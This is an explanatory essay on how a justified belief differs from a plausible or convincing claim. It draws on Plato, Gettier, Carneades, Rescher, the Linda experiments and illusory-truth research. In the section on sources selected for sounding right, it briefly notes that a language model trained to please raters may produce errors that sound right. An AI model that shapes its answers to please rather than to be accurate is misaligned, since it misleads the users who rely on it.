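# Justification and plausibility: what separates a warranted belief from a convincing claim

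## The difference between being persuaded and being justified

Epistemic justification is what makes a belief proper to hold from the standpoint of getting at the truth. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, disagree about what supplies it. Candidates include good reasons, a reliable way of forming beliefs, and a trustworthy person's word. A claim is convincing if it tends to produce belief, and plausible if it fits what the hearer already believes and how such claims usually sound. A claim can be both even when the hearer has no good grounds for believing it, and she may not notice, because a belief without grounds can feel the same as one with them. This old distinction now matters in practice to many people because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent statements on almost any subject, and the reader often has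 little besides the wording to judge them by.

### Plato on persuasion and knowledge

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates asks Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric, what his art produces. Gorgias answers that it produces persuasion, above all in law courts and assemblies. Socrates argues that belief and knowledge must differ, because there are false beliefs but no false knowledge. Teaching also persuades people, since someone who has learnt arithmetic is as convinced as someone who merely believes an orator. There are therefore two kinds of persuasion, one that gives knowledge and one that gives only belief. Gorgias concedes that orators produce the second kind. Socrates adds that nobody could teach a crowd about the important matters that courts and assemblies decide in so short a time.

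In Plato's *Gorgias*, Gorgias boasts that he has often persuaded patients to take their medicine when his brother, a doctor, could not. These cases are hard to classify. The patient's belief is presumably true, and the doctor has good grounds for it, but the patient was persuaded by Gorgias's skill, which might have worked just as well for a useless drug.

The *Theaetetus* takes up that situation. Socrates describes an Athenian court trying a robbery or an assault that no eyewitness can report, with a water-clock limiting the speeches. A good speaker persuades the judges of what actually happened, and they reach the correct verdict. Socrates argues that they have a true opinion but still lack knowledge, so the two cannot be the same thing.

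His reasons seem to conflict. He complains that the time is too short to teach the judges the truth, which suggests that a longer trial might give them knowledge. But he also describes the facts as ones that a person can know only by having seen them, in which case no length of trial would help. Nawar, a scholar who defends the passage, reports that even detailed discussions of it often find a gross inconsistency and blame careless writing. If only eyewitnesses can know such facts, then nobody born later knows any of the events in a history book, however good the book. Few people would accept that, so the safer lesson is the weaker one that a speaker's skill can lead an audience to a true belief, but a true belief gained that way is not knowledge.

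Theaetetus then remembers hearing that knowledge is true opinion accompanied by "reason" (Greek *logos*, an account or explanation). Socrates examines and rejects this definition too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*, the dialogue ends in an impasse, with all three of its definitions rejected.

Plato's *Meno* (in the 1924 translation) offers a more hopeful version. A man who has never been to the town of Larisa, but has a right opinion about the road, will guide travellers there just as well as a man who knows the way. Socrates explains why knowledge is still prized more highly by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, the legendary sculptor whose figures could move and would escape unless their owner fastened them down. True opinions likewise "run away out of the human soul" until their owner ties them down with "causal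 reasoning", a grasp of why the thing is so. They then become knowledge and stay. The persuaded judges lack this reasoning, so another good speech can change their minds.

### Truth, belief, justification and knowledge

The sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932" is true only because the bridge opened then. Truth depends on how things are, whether or not anyone can show it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026) gives the example of a coin that someone flips and never checks. It may have landed heads even if nobody will ever be able to tell. To believe the sentence about the bridge, as the word is used here, is to treat the question as settled. A sports fan who only thinks the home team is more likely to win does not yet believe that it will.

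A belief can be true without being knowledge. In an example from the same entry, William flips a coin and feels sure, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. It does, but nobody would say that he knew it would, because he lacked justification. The word "justification" can mislead, because it suggests that a believer must already have argued for her belief. Most people know that five plus five equals ten, though they have never tried to justify that belief and would hardly know where to begin. Partly for this reason, some philosophers prefer "warrant", a general word for any kind of proper grounding. Alvin Plantinga uses "warrant" more narrowly, for the property that turns true belief into knowledge.

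Together, these pieces form what textbooks call the traditional analysis of knowledge. On this analysis, a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and her belief in it is justified.

The analysis of knowledge as justified true belief may be less traditional than its reputation suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats its supposed wide acceptance as something of a convenient fiction, since it was mainly twentieth-century critics who spelled the analysis out. The most important critic was the American philosopher Edmund Gettier, who argued in the three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that justification, truth and belief are not enough for knowledge.

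Gettier began from two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if she is justified in believing one thing, and accepts another because she sees that the first entails it, she is justified in believing the other too. Suppose that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But the president was wrong, and Smith himself will get the job. By chance, Smith also has ten coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted. His conclusion is true and he believes it with good reason, but he plainly does not know it, because his evidence is about Jones's coins and his own coins make the conclusion true.

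Cases like this are much older than Gettier. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who sees a mirage, walks to the spot, and happens to find water there under a rock. The obvious fourth condition to add is that the believer must not have inferred her belief from anything false, but philosophers soon built cases in which she makes no inference at all. No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance since.

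Gettier's first assumption, that a justified belief can be false, is as important to the question of warranted belief as his result. Smith was justified in trusting the president, even though the president turned out to be wrong. Calling a claim warranted therefore describes the believer's relation to it, and learning later whether the claim was true does not settle whether she was entitled to believe it.

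A reader can also lose a justification she once had. A defeater is information that removes or weakens a justification one would otherwise have. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of taking a spoonful from a bowl marked "sugar" and discovering, when you taste your coffee, that the bowl holds salt. Until that sip, you were justified in thinking that it held sugar. Some defeaters are evidence against the belief itself, as when a reader who thinks that a bridge opened in March finds an official record giving another month. Others undermine the support for a belief without giving any reason to think it false, as when she learns that the old newspaper she relied on is a novelty reprint with invented dates.

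Philosophers use the word "defeater" in two ways, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes with an example about widgets that look blue under a blue light. If the observer comes to believe that the light is blue, she loses her justification for believing that the widgets are blue. If the light is blue but she has no idea that it is, she remains justified, but the color of the light may keep her from knowing that the widgets are blue. Smith is in this second position, because he would have lost his justification if he had learnt that Jones would not get the job.

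A convincing claim can create an unjustified belief, and it can also remove the justification for a good one, even if the claim is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a well-known case in which a library user correctly recognises Tom Grabit as he steals a book. Tom has no twin, but his mother, a compulsive liar, claims that Tom was abroad and that his twin brother was in the library. If the library user heard this and had no reason to doubt it, she would no longer be justified in believing that she saw Tom steal the book.

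### Having grounds and believing on them

A person may have excellent grounds for a claim and believe it, but not believe it *on* those grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ingrid, who ignores a great deal of good evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and then decides that it is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. She has justification available for the belief, which philosophers call propositional justification. But she bases the belief on superstition, so it lacks what they call doxastic justification (from the Greek word for belief). Dwayne Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, distinguishes having reasons for believing from believing for reasons.

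The basis of a belief is whatever produces or sustains it, which may differ from the reasons the believer could cite. Philosophers dispute what makes something the basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes Paul Moser's account, on which a reason is the basis of a belief if accepting the reason causally sustains the belief in a normal, non-accidental way. Ingrid could recite accurate crime figures if someone pressed her tomorrow, but her belief would still be based on the cat.

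A second dispute concerns what kinds of fact can justify a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes the two main positions. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on what lies within the believer's perspective, which usually means what she can become aware of by reflection. Externalists hold that it may also depend on facts outside her perspective, such as whether the process that produced her belief usually yields true beliefs, as in Alvin Goldman's theory.

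### One sentence, four believers

Four people believe that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932, and all four are equally sure of it.

One person has read about a bridge's opening in a newspaper printed the week it opened. The report was written by a reporter who attended. Had the bridge opened in April, the paper would almost certainly have reported it then, and she would now believe it opened in April. Anyone who doubts her can read the same report.

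Another person heard the date from a historian of the city. He has seen no document and could not name one. His grounds are the historian's word and whatever reason he has for thinking that historians get such dates right and that this one was speaking seriously. If the historian worked from good sources, the belief is soundly connected to the event, but mostly by somebody else's work.

The third looked at a photograph of the bridge. The steel arch and heavy pylons looked early 1930s to him, and March 1932 came to mind. The style may support the decade a little, but not the month. He would have said March 1932 even if the bridge had opened in October 1931. He is in the same position as William with the coin. This would be true even if he had once read the newspaper and had a copy in his desk, as long as his belief still rested on the photograph and the hunch. Like Ingrid, he would then have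 good grounds but not be using them.

The last asked a language model and read the sentence on her screen. What she has depends partly on how the sentence came about.

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing. At each point in the writing, a procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next a little more probable. Developers then train the model further on requests and answers, reinforcing answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly, so that it replies to a question instead of merely continuing it. To produce an answer, the software picks a piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. This procedure does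 not require checking a record of the bridge's opening, although many current systems can also search the web and add the results to the text used to generate the answer.

The training text presumably gives the date of such a famous bridge many times, so the answer is likely to be right. But the user sees only a well-formed sentence, and a made-up date for an obscure footbridge could come in a sentence just as well formed. Some researchers have coined the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible wording replaces judgement. An internalist would ask what the user herself has to go on, such as her experience with earlier answers or a source she has opened. An externalist could also ask how often the system answers such questions correctly, whether or not she has any idea of the figure.

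A reliable source cannot always show its work. Chicken-sexers are the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as reliably sorting male chicks from female ones with no idea how they do it, so asking for their reasons would not help. A claim can also come with a source that anyone can check but that doesn't support it. Suppose the man with the photograph cites a page in a real book on bridges, and the page describes the steelwork without mentioning when the bridge opened. Anyone can look up the page, but it gives no support for his claim. The user of the language model therefore has two separate questions to ask about her belief: whether a reliable process produced it, and whether anyone can trace its support back to evidence that bears it out.

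## Plausibility and when it counts as evidence

A reader may not know whether a reliable process produced a sentence, or be able to trace its support, but she can still notice whether it sounds right. That can be good evidence that the sentence is true or almost none, depending mainly on whether the source's false sentences also sound right.

### Plausibility, probability, coherence and persuasiveness

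A claim's plausibility depends on how well it fits a hearer's beliefs and how much it sounds like other claims of its kind, so the same sentence can be plausible to one person and not to another. "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932" fits what most people know about large steel bridges, and it gives a month and a year, as such claims usually do. A woman who misremembers crossing the bridge in 1929 will find the sentence implausible because it contradicts what she believes.

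Probability here means how likely a claim is to be true given some body of evidence. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, so they cannot both be above one half. Plausibility has no such limit. Welch (2017), in *Coping with Ethical Uncertainty*, surveys the many senses that theorists have given the word, and cites the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton for the point that a claim and its denial can both be plausible. Walton's example is an old courtroom argument that Plato and Aristotle both discuss. In Aristotle's version, a strong man is accused of assault. It is plausible that he did it, because he is strong, but also plausible that he didn't, because he would have known that everyone would suspect him.

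Coherence is a relation among claims, whether or not anyone believes them. A set of falsehoods can cohere, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Presumption and the Practices of Tentative Cognition* points out. A fantasy novel can be coherent, for example, yet no adult finds it plausible that dragons burned the town. A coherent story becomes plausible to someone only when it also fits what she believes about the world.

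Plausible claims are often persuasive, but so are claims that are merely easy to read or often repeated. An implausible claim can persuade people once they see an argument for it. Most people doubt that a group of 23 is more likely than not to include two people who share a birthday, but they believe it once someone takes them through the arithmetic. Conversely, a detective may find an alibi entirely plausible and still not believe it, because she knows the suspect has had a week to prepare it.

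### Carneades and the persuasive impression

Carneades, who led the Academy, the school Plato founded, in the second century BCE, gave the first detailed defence of plausibility as a guide to action. His opponents, the Stoics, held that some impressions are so clear and accurate that they could not be false, and that a wise person accepts only these. The Academics replied that a false impression could look exactly like any true one. A dreamer feels certain of what he sees, and an observer can mistake a man for his identical twin. The Stoics answered that nobody would then have any basis for deciding what to do.

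According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004), he replied that persuasive impressions are a sufficient basis. The Greek word is *pithanon*, which Cicero translated as *probabilis* and English translators have rendered as "persuasive", "convincing", "plausible" and "probable". *Pithana and probabilia* (2018) proposes that for Carneades an impression is persuasive at first because its content is consistent with views the person already holds. On that reading, his starting point was nearly the same as the idea of plausibility defined above.

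Carneades thought that people should look beyond their first impressions. In *Living in Doubt*, Obdrzalek (2006) sets out the three grades of impression that the later sceptic Sextus Empiricus attributes to him. The lowest is a vivid impression that seems true. The next must also conflict with none of the person's other impressions. The highest must also pass deliberate tests, such as whether the light was good and the object was close enough to see.

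How far to test an impression before accepting it depends on how much is at stake and how much time there is. A man enters an unlit room, takes a coil of rope for a snake, and jumps over it. When he comes back, it has not moved, but he knows that snakes lie still when they are cold, so he prods it with a stick. He accepts that it is not a snake only when it still does not move. For a voyage of four miles, with a good crew and fair weather, a sensible man will plan on arriving without such checks. No amount of testing rules out error, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the theory as an early form of fallibilism, the view that one can have good grounds without certainty.

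Carneades's own beliefs are hard to establish. He wrote nothing, and his pupil Clitomachus, who reportedly recorded his teaching in 400 books, admitted that he never found out what Carneades believed. Scholars also disagree about how to read the theory. On a weak reading, following a persuasive impression means going along with whatever one finds convincing, with no commitment to its truth. On a strong reading, which Obdrzalek defends, it means taking the impression to be probably true. The weak reading explains how a sceptic could act, but she needs something like the strong reading to have a reason to expect that her actions will succeed.

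The strong reading has a problem, however. Sextus reports that persuasive impressions are mostly true, but it is not obvious how a sceptic could know this. She would need some other way of telling which impressions were true before she could count them. Obdrzalek concedes that her interpretation risks committing Carneades to the unsceptical view that people occasionally have infallible access to the truth.

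### Rescher's rules

In *Plausible Reasoning* (1976), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher gave a formal theory of plausibility for people who have to work with imperfect or conflicting information. As Welch describes it, a claim's plausibility depends on the reliability of its sources, which can be people, memory, common knowledge or even principles such as simplicity. If three sources with reliabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 support a claim, its plausibility is normally 0.7, the reliability of the best source. The two weaker sources add nothing, even though agreement between independent sources would usually raise a probability.

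Plausibility in Rescher's sense is different from fit, because a claim from an excellent source scores high on his scale even if it fits badly with the hearer's other beliefs. A short review of the book and his *Dialectics* quotes his contrast between plausibility, which ranks claims by the standing of what supports them, and probability, which weighs alternatives by the content of the supporting considerations.

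Rescher's central rule is that a conclusion entailed by mutually consistent premises is at least as plausible as the least plausible premise. *Rules for Plausible Reasoning* (Walton, 1992) shows that, under this rule, the conjunction of two consistent claims, "A and B", is exactly as plausible as the less plausible of the two. The conjunction entails each claim, so it cannot be more plausible than either. A and B together entail the conjunction, so it cannot be less plausible than the less plausible claim.

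By contrast, a conjunction can be less probable than any of its parts. If someone predicts that a fair coin will land heads on each of the next two tosses, each prediction has a probability of 0.5, and the probability that both are right is 0.25. If each prediction also had a plausibility of 0.5, Rescher's rule would give the pair 0.5. The gap grows as an argument gains premises. Ten independent premises that each have a probability of 0.9 have only about a 35% chance of all being true, whereas ten premises that each have a plausibility of 0.9 have a joint plausibility of 0.9.

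Walton uses the coin to object to the rule, since the double prediction seems less plausible than either part. He also imagines good evidence that Jones is under five feet tall, and separate good evidence that Jones is an All-Star forward for the Los Angeles Lakers. Each claim may be highly plausible, but hardly anyone would find it plausible that both are true. Rescher does require the claims to be "materially consonant", meaning compatible with certain basic facts. But Walton complains that Rescher never says which facts, so a user cannot tell when the rule applies.

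The rule is most convincing as advice for debate. A critic will attack the weakest premise, so a speaker who wants agreement should not claim more for the conclusion than that premise can support. The resulting number is not the chance that the conclusion is true.

Theorists have proposed much looser measures than Rescher's. Welch describes one by Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern in which the values can be labels such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers. But it still requires that a claim be no more plausible than anything it entails. A famous experiment showed that plausibility in the everyday sense breaks even this rule.

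### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave people a description of an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The psychologists wrote the description to fit an active feminist but not a bank teller.

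They first asked 88 undergraduates to rank eight statements about Linda by how much she resembled the typical member of each group. As expected, 85% put "active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", and "bank teller" below both. This ranking is reasonable, because Linda does resemble a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. But when other groups ranked the statements by how *probable* they were, the average rankings were almost identical to those for resemblance, with a correlation of 0.98.

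In a more direct test, Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 undergraduates just two options and asked which was more probable. They found that 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". This cannot be right, for a reason that takes one line:

P(A and B) = P(A) − P(A and not B) ≤ P(A), because no probability is below zero.

If five in every hundred women like Linda are bank tellers, then at most five in every hundred are feminist bank tellers. Psychologists call the error of ranking "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller" the conjunction fallacy. Linda's description seems to cause the error. When the researchers introduced her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everybody ranked "feminist bank teller" as less likely than either "feminist" or "bank teller" alone.

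Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. When they changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the proportion making the error fell, but only to 57%. When people chose which statement to bet on for a ten-dollar prize, 56% still picked the conjunction. Education helped more. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error when rating the statements on a scale.

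A more serious objection concerns the word "probable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that it has many non-mathematical meanings in ordinary speech, including "plausible" and "credible". Listeners work out the intended meaning by assuming that what the speaker says is relevant. The description of Linda would be irrelevant to a mathematical question about conjunctions, so sensible people conclude that the question is about something else.

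Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to solve the Linda problem and then to pick, from a list, the words that best matched how they had understood "probability". Of the 64 choices, 88% were non-mathematical, and the most common were "possibility", "conceivability", "plausibility" and "reasonableness". In another study, they first asked some students how typical Linda was of each group, which gave those students less reason to read "probable" as another question about typicality. The error rate was 59% with the extra question and 88% without it. Among students who reasoned aloud, it was 27% with the question and 82% without. When the researchers asked 20 students *how many* of 200 women like Linda were in each group, none made the error. They attribute part of that last effect to asking for estimates instead of rankings.

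Tversky and Kahneman anticipated a version of this objection. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times, and offered people $25 if the sequence they chose appeared. Two of the options were red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so the shorter one is the better bet. But the longer one has a higher proportion of green, so it looks more like what this die would produce. Of the 125 people who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one. They could not have misread the word "probability", because the instructions did not contain it.

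The results of a study of professional forecasters are also hard to explain as a misreading of the question. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some forecasters how probable it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others judged the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations. Both groups answered in percentages, so they are unlikely to have taken "probable" to mean "conceivable". The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break. Each forecaster saw only one version, as the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* notes, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean "a break without an invasion".

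Hertwig and Gigerenzer are probably right that misreading explains a good part of the 85%, though the results with dice and forecasters make it unlikely to explain all of it. How much it explains matters a great deal to psychologists who study rationality, but much less for distinguishing plausibility from probability. Students who misread the question answered one about plausibility instead, and those who understood it let plausibility decide a question about probability. In both cases, the added detail made the statement they put first more plausible and less probable.

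The same thing can happen wherever someone fills in a story. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer who guesses at an unproven motive. The guess makes the case more coherent and may make it more convincing to the jury, but each added guess can only lower the probability that the whole account is true.

### The value of sounding right

Plausibility is some evidence that a claim is true. Common things usually seem more typical than rare ones, and true claims tend to fit the beliefs of a person who has many true beliefs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how strong this evidence is in a particular case.

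The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 70% is odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33. When a hearer notices that a claim sounds right, her new odds should be:

new odds = old odds × P(sounds right if true) / P(sounds right if false)

The fraction on the right measures the strength of the evidence. If it is 1, sounding right tells her nothing.

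Two hypothetical lists each give the opening dates of 1,000 obscure bridges, and 700 of the dates on each list are true. A hurried copyist made one list, and his errors are slips of the pen, which often produce odd dates, such as 1392 for a railway bridge. A forger made the other and chose false dates that would sound right. A reader thinks 95% of the true dates on each list sound right, along with 30% of the copyist's false dates and 90% of the forger's.

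| | Copyist's list | Forger's list |
|---|---|---|
| True dates that sound right | 665 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| False dates that sound right | 90 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Share of right-sounding dates that are true | 88% | 71% |

For the copyist, the fraction is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, which raises the odds from 2.33 to about 7.4 and the probability from 70% to 88%. For the forger, it is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability only from 70% to 71%. A date that sounds right sounds equally right on either list. The lists differ in how often false dates sound right, and the reader cannot observe this because she does not know which dates are false.

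The forger's list also shows that plausibility is useful as evidence only if a source's plausible claims are true more often than its other claims. It is not enough for them to be mostly true, as Carneades' were supposed to be. The forger's plausible dates are mostly true, at 71%, but so are his dates in general.

On either list, sounding wrong is still evidence that a date is false. Only 14% of the copyist's odd-sounding dates are true. On the forger's list, 54% of them are true, compared with 70% of all dates on that list. But only 65 of the forger's 1,000 dates sound odd, so the reader will seldom have this evidence.

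A reader can easily misuse this calculation by counting the same fit twice. The starting figure of 70% has to be the share of the source's claims that she would expect to be true before looking at a particular one. If she has already raised her estimate because a date fits what she knows about bridges, she cannot raise it again because the date sounds right.

The fraction also depends on who is reading and what the alternatives are. A historian of engineering might notice many of the forger's false dates, so plausibility would be better evidence for her. But March 1932 and April 1932 may sound equally right even to her for the Sydney Harbour Bridge. If so, how plausible a date sounds might help her choose the decade but not the month.

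### Sources selected for sounding right

Selection can happen in two ways, with different results for the reader. Suppose an editor strikes every date that sounds wrong from the copyist's list. Of the 755 dates left, 88% are true, so the list has improved. But now every date on it sounds right, and a reader who thinks as the editor does gains nothing by applying the same test, because the editor has already applied it. The forger, by contrast, leaves as many false dates on his list as if he had chosen them carelessly, and only makes them harder to notice.

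Someone who sees only the finished list cannot tell which of these has happened. An honest person can also produce the forger's result. A writer who fills each gap in her knowledge with the most natural guess will make errors that sound right. A language model may do the same if its training rewards answers for pleasing the people who rate them. In some settings, sounding right even counts against a claim. The setter of a trick quiz picks questions whose obvious answer is wrong, so a contestant who knows this should distrust the first answer that comes to mind.

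Plausibility is a fair guide when a source's errors tend to sound wrong, as with a tired copyist or a child guessing at an answer, but a poor one when someone, or some process, has selected the source for sounding right. The reader then needs a test that is likely to give different results for true and false claims. In Carneades' example, a man in a dark room has to decide whether he is looking at a rope or a snake. Its stillness tells him little, because a cold snake also lies still, so he prods it with a stick, which would probably make a snake move.

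## The feeling of knowing

The easiest way for a reader to check a date she doubts is to ask herself whether she already knows it. She will often have a sense of whether she knows it before she can recall it. For example, she may be sure that she knows the capital of Australia even if she can't produce the name. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing, the sense that one has the right answer or could produce or recognise it. It is useful as a test only if people have it more often when they are right than when they are wrong. In most experiments they do, but for a reason that also makes the feeling misleading on certain questions.

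### What produces the feeling

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, ran the first experiments on the feeling of knowing, one with 22 people and the other with 16. Participants tried to answer general-knowledge questions from memory. For each answer they could not recall, they predicted whether they would recognise it. They then took a multiple-choice test on those questions. Their predictions were fairly accurate, and Hart concluded that people have some means of monitoring what is in their memory.

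Later studies also found the feeling to be better than chance but far from perfect. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, gave a similar test to 32 students and measured the match between feeling and recognition with a statistic called gamma. Gamma uses pairs of questions in which a person recognised one answer, missed the other, and had a stronger feeling about one of the two. It is the share of those pairs in which the stronger feeling went with the recognised answer, minus the share in which it went with the missed one. The students' average was 0.29, so the stronger feeling went with the recognised answer in roughly 65% of such pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the shortfall comes from the test itself, because a student with no idea of the answer can still pick it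 by guessing or by ruling out the other options.

The Israeli psychologist Asher Koriat doubted that people can look into their memories the way Hart supposed. In his accessibility account, the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind during the search and how easily, whether or not it is correct. Someone trying to remember the capital of Australia may think of a harbour, an opera house and a name beginning with S. These all belong to Sydney, but they make the person feel as close to the answer as clues to Canberra would.

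To test the account, Koriat (1995) sorted questions by how readily they brought answers to mind and by how many of those answers were right. The feeling was stronger on questions for which more people came up with answers, whether or not those who felt it could later recognise the correct one. On questions that mostly drew right answers, the average correlation between the feeling and later recognition was 0.31. On questions that mostly drew wrong answers, it was −0.18, so a stronger feeling went with slightly worse recognition. He concluded that people have "no privileged access to the contents of their memory" beyond what they can retrieve, so the feeling is usually right only because most of what they retrieve is right.

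Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, note that studies disagree about whether the accuracy of the retrieved fragments also affects the feeling. But the feeling can respond to things unrelated to the answer. In two experiments, Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2016), in *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, found that people judged themselves more likely to recognise an answer when they saw the question in a familiar setting.

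### Confidence and the common answer

People also feel more or less confident in answers they have already given. Koriat's work on this feeling began in 1975, when he asked people to match pairs of opposites in languages they did not know, such as *tuun* and *luk*, with English pairs such as "deep" and "shallow". They got 58.1% right, somewhat better than chance. More surprisingly, they seemed to know which guesses were good, since they were right 54% of the time when they called an answer a wild guess and 66% when they were most confident. In a follow-up, he added many words whose sounds suggest the wrong meaning, and on those words people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

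In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) found the same pattern with general knowledge: confidence followed the answer that most people gave, whether or not it was true. He gave 41 students 105 questions with two possible answers each, and asked how confident they were in each choice, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. On the 35 questions that a clear majority got right, the gamma correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.47. On the 13 that a clear majority got wrong, it was −0.24. The students answered only 22.9% of those 13 correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing, yet their average confidence was 69.2%. The better-informed half of the group showed the same reversal.

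None of the students saw the others' answers, so something in each student's thinking must have produced the match. One possible explanation is speed, because students reached the common answer faster than the uncommon one, even when it was wrong, and were more confident in answers they reached quickly. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) offers a fuller explanation. A person answering a question thinks of several considerations, and her confidence depends on how consistently they favour one answer. Different people think of much the same considerations. If most of these favour Sydney, most people will choose Sydney, and each of them will feel sure because little came to mind against it.

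In *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, Koriat (2018) brought together 16 experiments with tasks such as comparing line lengths, remembering sentences, predicting other people's preferences, and deciding whether Toronto or Venice is further north (Venice is). In all 16, people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on ordinary items, but the pattern reversed on misleading items.

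Koriat had to search for many of these misleading items because they are uncommon. When researchers drew questions at random from a subject, such as the populations of European countries, people usually got between 72% and 80% right. That supports trusting one's confidence in everyday matters. But a misleading question does not feel misleading, so a person cannot tell from her confidence whether she has met one.

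### Repetition and the sense of truth

Experimenters can also produce a sense of truth deliberately, by repeating a statement. In 1977, the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared every time. The average rating of those 20 rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, although the students had received no new evidence for them. Ratings of the other statements stayed about the same. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

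The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to read or think about, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth. If this is right, other ways of making a statement easier to read should have the same effect. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz printed statements in black or yellow on a white background. People judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, but did not do so for the yellow ones. But the effect of contrast has been less dependable than that of repetition. According to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, experiments that vary the visual contrast of statements have had mixed results. A rival explanation is that repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory, so that the statement seems more coherent.

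The most complete estimate of the effect comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), which combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The researchers measured the difference between ratings of repeated and new statements in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings spread. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which is small by the usual conventions. The effect varied a good deal between studies and was only 0.17 for news headlines.

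In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. The statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them.

In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested whether knowledge protects people from being taken in by repeated false statements. In one experiment, they checked afterwards what each participant knew and found that repetition had raised the truth ratings even of false statements that contradicted that knowledge. A higher rating is not the same as belief, since someone who hears twice that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth may find the claim slightly less absurd and still reject it. But the result does mean that people who have the right answer in memory don't always use it. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims,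 even for climate science endorsers* reports a similar result on a subject where people have firm views.

How people read a statement the first time matters more than what they know. Ye and colleagues found that repetition had an effect of 0.47 when participants simply read the statements the first time, but only 0.10 when they had to judge whether each was true. Individual experiments suggest that this protection fades after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Telling people which statements were false worked much better, and on average they then rated those statements as less true than new ones.

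### Whether seeming true is a reason to believe

These experiments show that the feeling is fallible, but a fallible source can still justify a belief. Smith, for example, was justified in trusting the company president, who turned out to be wrong. In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that if something seems true to a person, she has at least some justification for believing it, unless she also has a defeater. He calls this view phenomenal conservatism, after "phenomenon" in its old sense of an appearance.

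Huemer uses "seeming" to mean a state of mind that is distinct from belief. For example, a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Seemings can come from the senses, memory, introspection or intellectual intuition. They also differ from wishes. A man may be inclined to believe that he will go to heaven because he wants it to be true, even though it doesn't seem true to him. In that case, Huemer's principle gives him no justification for the belief.

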